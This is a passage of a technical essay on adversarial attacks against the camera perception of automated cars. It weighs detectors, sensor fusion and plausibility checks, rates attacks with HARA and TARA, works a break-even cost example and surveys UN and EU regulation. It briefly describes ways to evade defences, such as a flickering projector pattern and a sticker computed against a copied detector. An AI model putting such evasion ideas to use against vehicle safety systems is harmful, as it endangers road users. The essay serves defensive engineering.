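That rules ObjectSeeker out for emergency braking on such a computer, but a manufacturer could run it on recorded images. If a car missed a mapped sign, an engineer could apply the masks to the saved frames and see whether the sign is detected once part of the scene is covered. Either an adversarial patch or an ordinary sticker could cause that result, so somebody would still have to look at the site.

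### False alarms and waiting for more frames

An attack detector only flags images that look manipulated, without trying to restore the correct answer. Rossolini's detectors, for example, look for unusually strong activity inside the network, and *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* proposes checking whether the results of several vision tasks agree.

Even a very good detector raises many false alarms, because it checks so many frames. If it is wrong on 0.1% of clean frames, at 30 frames a second it raises

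0.001 × 30 × 3,600 = 108 false alarms an hour.

Suppose a car meets one attack in 1,000 hours of driving, the attack lasts two seconds, and the detector flags all 60 frames. If the detector also flags 0.1% of clean frames, it raises about 108,000 false alarms in that time, and only about one flagged frame in 1,800 is under attack. Braking at every alarm would therefore make the car far more dangerous than having no detector.

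Requiring several flagged frames in a row helps if the errors are independent, because the chance that *k* given clean frames are all flagged is then 0.001ᵏ, or one in a billion for three frames. But consecutive frames look alike, so errors tend to come in runs. The third column assumes that the frame after a false alarm is also flagged 90% of the time, with the total still at 108 flagged frames an hour.

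| Flagged frames required in a row | False alarms an hour, independent errors | False alarms an hour, errors in runs | Added delay | Distance at 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 108 | 11 | None | None |
| 2 | 0.1 | 10 | 33 ms | 0.5 m |
| 3 | 0.0001 | 9 | 67 ms | 0.9 m |
| 10 | Practically none | 4 | 300 ms | 4.2 m |
| 30 | Practically none | 0.5 | 967 ms | 13.4 m |

If errors are independent, waiting for three frames reduces false alarms to about one in 9,300 hours, and the car travels less than a metre during the delay. If errors come in runs, waiting for 30 frames still leaves one false alarm every two hours, and the delay uses up almost the whole stopping distance from 50 km/h. An engineer can't tell from the error rate per frame alone which column applies, and has to measure how long false alarms last on continuous driving video.

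An attacker can also exploit the wait. A projector that shows its pattern for two frames and then switches off for one never triggers a detector that needs three flagged frames in a row. A detector that needs, say, six of the last ten would catch it. An attacker with a copy of the detector can compute a pattern that fools the perception network without triggering the detector, although avoiding detection usually makes the attack weaker. If the car stops whenever the detector flags a possible attack, an attacker can also stop it with a poster that triggers the detector.

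The number of false alarms a car can tolerate depends on what it does in response. In AdROD's second mode, an alarm only triggers more computation. The system tracks objects with the ordinary detector and starts the random variants when an object disappears abruptly and does not reappear. The monitoring takes about 3% of the network's computing time, and a false alarm briefly slows processing but does not trigger the brakes.

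Wu and colleagues tried different waiting times in an outdoor test. Waiting one frame let the attack succeed in 3.3% of frames, but almost every momentary loss of an object started the variants. Waiting three frames raised the success rate to 5.8%, and waiting five raised it to 7.9%. They chose three, which is a tenth of a second at 30 frames a second. During an attack the system ran at 13.9 frames a second on average, compared with 5.4 when it used all ten variants constantly.

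### A second sensor and plausibility checks

Sensor fusion requires extra hardware, and its effect on ordinary driving depends on the rule for combining the sensors. Suppose camera and lidar each miss one pedestrian in 100 and each report a non-existent obstacle once in 100 hours. If either sensor can trigger braking and their errors are independent, the car misses one pedestrian in 10,000 but brakes needlessly about twice in 100 hours. If both have to agree, needless braking almost disappears, but the car misses about two pedestrians in 100. Heavy fog can impair both sensors at once, so a car that brakes when either sensor reports an obstacle will in practice miss more than one pedestrian in 10,000.

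If either sensor can trigger braking, a printed sheet of paper is not enough to hide a pedestrian, even for an attacker who knows the design. Few of the filters remain this effective against such an attacker.

A plausibility check compares the network's output with what is physically or logically possible. A pedestrian cannot be four metres tall, and a stop sign 30 metres ahead does not vanish while the car drives towards it. AdROD checks for such disappearances and adds 3% to computing time. Its main weakness is that it must first detect the object at least once. If a sticker hides the object from the first frame, there is no track to lose, and an attacker who knows about the check will aim for that. In Wu and colleagues' example, three published patches failed to do this. The detector tracked the sign at a distance and lost it only as the car came closer. A map can fill this gap for permanent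 signs, but not for pedestrians.

### Industry requirements

Most research compares defences by how they work and how many attacks they stop, which leaves out much of what a car maker needs to know. In *Defenses against Evasion Attacks in the Eyes of Automotive Industry*, Wainakh, Schwalbe and colleagues (2025) criticise earlier surveys for focusing on differences in method without linking defences to defined industry requirements. They derived practical requirements from industry standards and the particular needs of cars, sorted defences by life-cycle stage, and reviewed 78 of them on that basis. According to IEEE (2026), the engineering association that published the survey, the contributors come from the automotive supplier AUMOVIO and the University of Lübeck, and their method is meant to help companies choose a suitable defence for a given use.

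Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri, in *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems*, score 30 defences on whether they work in real time, adapt to new threats, use resources efficiently, and work in a way people can interpret. Their review covers 115 works on defence, but only 33 deal specifically with autonomous systems. A defence developed for classifying photographs may never have had to finish within 33 milliseconds.

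The defences that Wu and colleagues measured show how hard it is to meet all these criteria together. Adversarial training is fast and efficient in the car but adapts poorly to new attacks, while ObjectSeeker withstands any pattern within its size limit but is far too slow. Both lists of criteria cover only the defence itself, so a team would need to add a criterion for its effect on nominal performance in each part of the operational design domain, including the motorway distances at which randomisation did so badly.

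### Defences that also help with ordinary failures

The table lists what each measure can do for a car that nobody attacks.

| Measure | Ordinary failures it can reduce | What it can make worse |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Errors from camera grain and blur | Accuracy on clean images, and sometimes in fog |
| Median filter | Errors from camera grain | Detection of small, distant objects |
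| Patch removal | Few | Computing time |
| Attack detector | Few, unless it also flags unfamiliar or degraded images | False alarms |
| Second type of sensor | Misses at night and in glare | Needless braking, if either sensor can trigger it |
| Tracking and plausibility checks | Flickering detections and brief loss of view | Time to drop a false object |
| Map of permanent signs | Signs hidden by snow or blown over | Errors where the map is out of date |

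A team can justify the last three by counting the ordinary failures on record. In some of the Tesla crashes that NHTSA reviewed, radar might have revealed the vehicle ahead through the glare, and a check for abrupt disappearances might have detected that the system had lost track of it. Both measures also make it harder to hide a vehicle with an adversarial pattern, but they are worth having even if nobody ever tries. Patch removal helps only against attacks, so a team has to justify it by estimating how often people will attack.

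## Rating an attack beside an ordinary failure

Car makers already use separate procedures to rate ordinary failures and attacks. Hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA), from ISO 26262, covers hazards from malfunctions, and threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA), from ISO/SAE 21434, covers attacks. The two procedures measure likelihood in different ways, so a single list ranking both sets of results would be a poor guide to which risks to address first, even though the results look alike.

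### From a missed sign to an ASIL

For an automated car that stops at stop signs with nobody inside ready to brake, engineers start a HARA by defining the item, or function under analysis, as stopping at signs. They then combine driving situations with ways the function could go wrong, such as an urban junction with crossing traffic and a car that drives on. They rate each combination on three scales.

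| Class | Severity | Exposure | Controllability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Light or moderate injuries | Less than once a year for most drivers | At least 99% of people could avoid the harm |
| 2 | Severe injuries, survival probable | A few times a year | At least 90% could |
| 3 | Fatal injuries, or survival uncertain | At least once a month | Fewer than 90% could |
| 4 | – | On almost every journey | – |

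The engineers find the rating in a table, which is equivalent to adding the three class numbers. A total of 10 gives Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) D, the most demanding level, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Below 7, ordinary quality management is enough. The engineers then write a safety goal, such as stopping at every stop sign in the operational design domain, and assign it any ASIL from the table.

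Driving past the stop sign could kill someone (severity class 3), cars approach stop signs on almost every journey (exposure class 4), and nobody is ready to brake (controllability class 3). The total is 10, so the safety goal gets ASIL D. If the hazard arises only in thick fog, exposure might fall to class 2, which would lower the level to ASIL B.

Exposure describes only the driving situation and doesn't include how often the network fails in it. The ASIL then sets how rigorously the team has to develop the function. *Towards Audit Requirements for AI-Based Systems in Mobility* (Alagarswamy, Berghoff and colleagues, 2023) explains that ISO 26262 attaches recommendations to each ASIL, and that the team needs to implement any "highly recommended" measure.

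### From a sticker to a feasibility rating

A threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA) starts with the assets worth protecting, such as the integrity of the camera data. Security engineers describe threat scenarios and rate the impact of each on safety, finances, operation and privacy. They then work out the steps an attacker would take, rate how feasible those steps are, and combine impact and feasibility into a risk level. They can treat the risk by avoiding it (dropping the function), reducing it, sharing it through contracts or insurance, or retaining it.

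ISO/SAE 21434 allows several methods for rating an attack's feasibility, one of which gives points for what the attacker needs, with more points for a harder attack. Up to 13 points count as high feasibility, 14 to 19 as medium, 20 to 24 as low, and 25 or more as very low. The table uses the example points from the standard's annex, but the classes chosen for each attack are only illustrative.

| What the attacker needs | Compute a sticker from a stolen copy of the network | Print a published sticker that works | Knock the sign over |
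|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Up to six months: 17 | A day: 0 | A day: 0 |
| Skill | Expert: 6 | None: 0 | None: 0 |
| Knowledge of the system | Confidential: 7 | Public: 0 | Public: 0 |
| Opportunity | Easy: 1 | Easy: 1 | Easy: 1 |
| Equipment | Specialised: 4 | Standard: 0 | Standard: 0 |
| Total | 35 | 1 | 1 |
| Feasibility | Very low | High | High |

If somebody posts a working pattern online, the sticker attack's feasibility rating goes from very low to high in a day, even if nobody ever prints the pattern. The published sticker then gets the same score as knocking the sign over, which vandals have long done. The points do not cover motive, so they cannot be used to predict how many people will try either attack.

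### Why the two ratings do not share a scale

The harm side of the two procedures matches fairly well, because ISO/SAE 21434 takes its classes for safety impact from the severity classes of ISO 26262. A death is a death in both. The likelihood side does not match. Exposure counts how often a situation arises, whereas feasibility measures how much effort an attack takes. To compare a sticker with fog, an engineer needs a count for the sticker too:

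encounters a year = attempts a year × cars that each attempt reaches.

How often an attack is attempted depends partly on its feasibility and partly on how many people want the result. There is only poor evidence on how many people do, and two highly feasible attacks could differ a thousandfold in how often vehicles encounter them.

Putting the sticker into a HARA does not solve the problem, because the rating depends on how the engineer words the situation. If the situation is encountering a stop sign, exposure is class 4 and the result is ASIL D, the most demanding level. If it is encountering a stop sign with a working sticker, exposure is class 1 at most and the result is ASIL A or lower.

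The final ratings also serve different purposes. ASIL C sets how rigorous development must be, while a high risk level in a TARA requires a decision about how to treat the risk. Neither rating measures the amount of expected harm, so the two can't be ranked against each other.

### Five network limitations, rated both ways

Pavlitska and colleagues applied both HARA and TARA to a camera-based perception network in a car with at least Level 3 automation. They defined the item once for both procedures, then identified and rated hazards and threats separately, and derived safety goals from the HARA and treatments from the TARA. They did this for each of the five limitations listed by Sämann and colleagues.

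In the HARA, the hazard for poor generalisation is that the car fails to detect objects in unfamiliar conditions and collides with them. The hazard for poor robustness is that crafted adversarial inputs make the network misclassify something. Pavlitska and colleagues put the robustness hazard in the worst class for controllability because a car at Level 4 or above has no driver to fall back on. They put implausible outputs, such as false obstacles, in the middle class because a driver might regain control.

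Their TARA contains nine threat scenarios.

| Limitation | Threat | Feasibility and reason | Risk | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | Unseen object makes the network fail | Medium, rare input | High | More varied data, detection of unfamiliar inputs |
| Generalisation | Shift in the data leads to missed objects | Medium, rare input | High | Uncertainty estimates, retraining |
| Efficiency | Fast-changing scenes slow perception | Medium, hard to exploit | Medium | Faster model, scheduling |
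| Efficiency | Late output affects planning | Low, internal issue | Low | Accept and monitor |
| Explainability | Manipulated input causes an error that is hard to trace | Medium, traceability gap | Medium | Explanation tools, logging |
| Plausibility | Inconsistent object causes a wrong control decision | Low, detectable if monitored | Medium | Plausibility constraints |
| Robustness | Crafted object adds noise to sensor data | Medium, physical access | High | Robust training, detection |
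| Robustness | Manipulated images poison the training data | High, easy injection | High | Monitoring of the dataset |
| Robustness | Sticker makes a vehicle look like empty road | Medium, physical proximity | High | Physical robustness, adversarial training |

Poor generalisation and poor robustness were rated high risk in all five scenarios, and no other limitation was rated high. These ratings support working on both, but they do not help a team decide which should get the next engineer, because five of the nine entries are "high" and the scale has no level above that.

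Some of the reasons also belong to a different kind of rating. "Rare input" describes how often a car will meet an unseen object by accident, but an attacker can bring such an object along, and its rarity doesn't make that harder. "Detectable if monitored" describes a defence. Injecting images into a training set is easy for someone with access to it, such as a labeller, but getting that access may be difficult.

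The main weakness of the risk levels is that Pavlitska and colleagues assigned them by their own judgement, without incident data or a wider panel of experts. They acknowledge that the result is inherently subjective. The equal ratings for generalisation and robustness are therefore the opinion of three researchers rather than a measurement, though they are still worth knowing.

Neither table has a column for how much a treatment worsens performance in ordinary driving. Adversarial training appears as a treatment for the sticker, although it usually lowers accuracy on clean images. A team that chose it would have to recheck the HARA to see whether the ordinary hazards had grown.

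### A break-even example with invented numbers

One way around the mismatch is to leave the ratings aside and count harm. All the numbers in this example are invented.

A million cars drive 12,000 km a year each, or 12 billion km in total. A defence makes the network slightly worse on ordinary roads and adds one harmful miss per billion km, which is 12 a year. When a car meets an attack, the chance of harm is 10% without the defence and 4% with it. If *A* is the number of encounters a year, *k* the added harmful misses per km, *D* the distance driven, and *p*₀ and *p*₁ the chances of harm without and with the defence, the defence pays when

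*A*(*p*₀ − *p*₁) > *kD*.

Here the right side is 12 and each encounter adds 0.06 to the left, so the break-even point is 12 / 0.06 = 200 encounters a year. Below that, the defence hurts more people than it protects.

| Change to the example | Added misses a year | Harm prevented per encounter | Break-even encounters a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 0.06 | 200 |
| A tenth of the added misses | 1.2 | 0.06 | 20 |
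| Ten times the added misses | 120 | 0.06 | 2,000 |
| Defence removes all harm from attacks | 12 | 0.10 | 120 |
| Attackers adapt, so harm falls only to 9% | 12 | 0.01 | 1,200 |
| Attacks rarely cause harm (1%, cut to 0.4%) | 12 | 0.006 | 2,000 |
| 100,000 cars instead of a million | 1.2 | 0.06 | 20 |

The smaller fleet breaks even at fewer encounters, but the rate is still one encounter a year for every 5,000 cars, so it doesn't depend on fleet size. Someone who thinks deliberate harm is twice as bad as accidental harm can halve the break-even point to 100.

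A tenfold change in the added misses, the harm prevented or the number of encounters shifts the comparison equally far, so the least certain estimate matters most. That is by far the number of encounters, because testing cannot show the manufacturer whether anyone will put a working sticker on a sign. The number is zero if there are no stickers on the road. If one person puts a working sticker on one sign and 100 of these cars pass it every day, the total reaches 200 on the second day and 36,500 by the end of the year.

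The added misses are also hard to measure. If the fleet already has 240 harmful misses a year, chance alone moves that figure by about 15 from one year to the next, so an extra 12 would not stand out even after a million cars had driven for a year. Before release, the team would have to estimate the added misses from recorded dangerous scenes, by counting the objects that the old network found but the defended one misses.

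But a team may well be able to find out whether there are any added misses. It makes sense to check this first, because if there are none, as may be the case with a second type of sensor, the team doesn't have to guess at *A*.

The manufacturer can develop the remaining defences but hold them back until attacks begin. Suppose that one year in ten has 5,000 encounters, spread evenly over the year, and the other nine have none. Running the defence all the time prevents 300 harmful misses in the bad year, or 30 a year on average, but adds 12 every year, so the average gain is 18 a year. If the manufacturer instead sends the defence to its cars one month after the attacks begin, it prevents 275 misses in the bad year and adds 11 in that year only, so the average gain is 26.4 a year. Waiting is better only if somebody notices the attacks within that month in at least 68% of the bad years.

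### Where the demands on manufacturers came from

European institutions asked for protection against adversarial attacks before anyone had recorded one. The EU's cybersecurity agency (ENISA) and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) published *Cybersecurity Challenges in the Uptake of Artificial Intelligence in Autonomous Driving* (Dede, Naydenov et al., 2021), which acknowledged that the evidence consisted of theoretical analysis and experiments in laboratories and controlled environments. It argued for acting anyway because the consequences could be dire and more automation on the roads might quickly change the situation.

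Dede and colleagues wanted manufacturers to validate networks and data throughout a vehicle's life, not just once during development. They also recommended security policies for the whole supply chain, including suppliers of pretrained networks, and plans for handling incidents. They saw developers' lack of AI security expertise as a major barrier. These recommendations don't establish how much effort attacks deserve compared with fog, but Dede and colleagues note that continuous validation would also find ordinary failures.

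Alagarswamy and colleagues, from the supplier ZF, Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) and a testing company, tried to turn such general demands into requirements an auditor could check. One of them, Christian Berghoff of the BSI, had also reviewed the ENISA and JRC report. They found that existing rules such as UN Regulation No. 155 and ISO 26262 did not cover AI-related aspects, and proposed 50 requirements to fill the gap. They tried three of them in an example audit of a traffic sign recognition system.

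One of the three, Requirement 7, is that performance must stay within an allowed worst-case error. The worst case can be weather, lighting or an adversarial attack. The requirement is highly recommended at every ASIL from A to D. An auditor can apply it without estimating how often attacks happen, which helps when no estimate exists.

However, likelihood matters again when somebody has to define the worst case. No network will pass an audit that allows a sticker of any size, and nearly every network will pass one that allows only stickers the manufacturer has trained on. Whoever sets the limit has to judge which stickers are worth worrying about. Alagarswamy and colleagues rate the requirement as easy to test but complex to apply, with major work needed to make it concrete for each use.

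### What assessors ask for now

UN Regulation No. 155 is the main binding rule on attacks. New vehicle types must meet its cybersecurity requirements to be approved in the EU, and the requirements apply to both driver assistance and automated driving. According to the NIS Cooperation Group, the manufacturer's certified security process must cover the sensors and perception, and its threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA) must include the manipulation of sensors and perception data. According to guidance listed by GlobalAutoRegs, the authority must also share its cybersecurity information with other countries' authorities before a first approval, and they then have 14 days to comment.

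This can be reconciled with the finding that Regulation 155 ignores AI. The regulation requires manufacturers to assess the threat of manipulated perception data, but it does not specify how well a network must withstand an adversarial sticker. Two manufacturers could both comply, one by hardening its network and the other by arguing that a second sensor makes hardening unnecessary.

Two voluntary documents cover the network itself in more detail. As Pavlitska and colleagues describe them, ISO/PAS 8800 gives the most comprehensive guidance on risks specific to machine learning, and recommends redundancy, robustness testing and data augmentation. UL 4600, an American standard for evaluating autonomous products, names adversarial vulnerabilities and requires rigorous justification of safety claims. A developer who follows it can still conclude that a given attack does not matter, but must write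 down the reasons.

The EU AI Act applies to cars only indirectly. It amends the EU's vehicle safety law so that type-approval must take account of the Act's requirements for AI systems that serve as safety components, including data quality, risk management, human oversight, and an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. In effect, the Commission must take account of these requirements when it writes technical rules for vehicles, and car makers will meet them by following those rules. In January 2026, the NIS Cooperation Group expected full implementation on 2 August 2027. That date is probably too early now, because The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law had moved the Act's high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

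On 24 June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first global rules for cars that perform the complete driving task. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports two votes on identical sets of rules. One vote created Regulation 185 (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026) under a 1958 agreement, whose members accept each other's approvals. The other added the rules to a 1998 agreement that includes the United States, Canada and China. Under the 1998 agreement, the rules take effect in a country only if it adopts them through its own process, as NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains.

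Reports differ on when Regulation 185 takes effect. WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes it as about a month away, but the secretary of the UN working party behind the rules told reporters it would be January 2027. The later date is more likely, since the 1958 agreement gives countries six months to object. Official guidance on interpreting the rules was also unfinished. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) describes a spring draft, with a revised version due in September.

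The rules cover Level 3 and above. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes the draft a month before its adoption. The manufacturer must submit a safety case (a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence) and show that the system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. The system must include cybersecurity and software update capabilities, and the manufacturer must report significant safety events once the cars are on the road. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's representative told the UN forum that the rules rely more on the safety case, the manufacturer's safety management and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests.

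A careful human driver would stop at a stop sign with a patterned adversarial sticker on it, so a car that drives on does worse than that driver in this scene. Even a rare sticker counts heavily if authorities apply the human-driver standard scene by scene, but it hardly counts if they apply it to all driving. The guidance could specify which reading applies, but until it does, the manufacturer has to choose one and defend it.

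### The decision record

No authority sets a numerical weight for attacks, so the manufacturer needs to record how it chose its own. A useful entry includes the finding, the decision, the evidence, and the event that would cause the decision to be reconsidered. The entries below are for an imaginary car with a Level 2 system that displays stop signs but does not brake for them.

| Finding | Decision | Evidence | Event that reopens the case |
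|---|---|---|---|
| Snow hides stop signs | Reduce, with a map of permanent signs | Winter test drives contain missed signs | Cars keep missing signs that are on the map |
| A patterned sticker hides a stop sign | Monitor | In published tests, 2 of 30 combinations hid a sign from a production car, and the driver is still responsible for stopping | One pattern works on this model, or an update lets the car brake for signs |
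| A laser hides a stop sign | Accept | The equipment is expensive and visible from the street | Somebody demonstrates a cheap, portable version |
| A purchased network may contain a backdoor | Reduce, by checking where its data and weights came from | Release tests would probably miss the trigger | The supplier changes its data or its starting network |

Monitoring a risk differs from accepting it only if someone collects the data and knows what result would change the decision. For the sticker, this means investigating mapped signs that cars miss in clear weather. A single confirmed pattern should reopen the case. One sticker can produce 200 encounters in two days, so it makes no sense to wait for the break-even number.

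The most tempting error in such a record is to cite "no recorded attacks" as evidence of no risk. If only one attack in a hundred is noticed, about 300 could have happened without any being recorded. That would be above the break-even point in the example even if each attack reached just one car.

A team can also easily count one weakness twice, because poor robustness appears in both the HARA and the TARA. Suppose a network's sensitivity to small disturbances causes 30 crashes a year in rain and an estimated five from stickers, for a total of 35. A team that enters 35 in each analysis and adds them gets 70, and will spend too much on this weakness and too little on other problems, such as unfamiliar vehicles. The opposite mistake is to merge the two entries and close both when the network passes its rain tests, even though stickers may still cause crashes.

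For any test of a defence, the record should also state what the attacker knew. In the break-even example, an attacker who adapts to the defence raises the break-even point from 200 encounters to 1,200, so a defence that looked worthwhile may not be.

An approval certificate under Regulation 155 shows that an authority accepted the manufacturer's process for managing such threats. It is not evidence that a particular network detects a stop sign with a sticker on it. An over-the-air update may also replace that network a month later, and the new weights can change both which signs the car misses in rain and which stickers work as attacks. Each entry should therefore name the version of the weights it covers.
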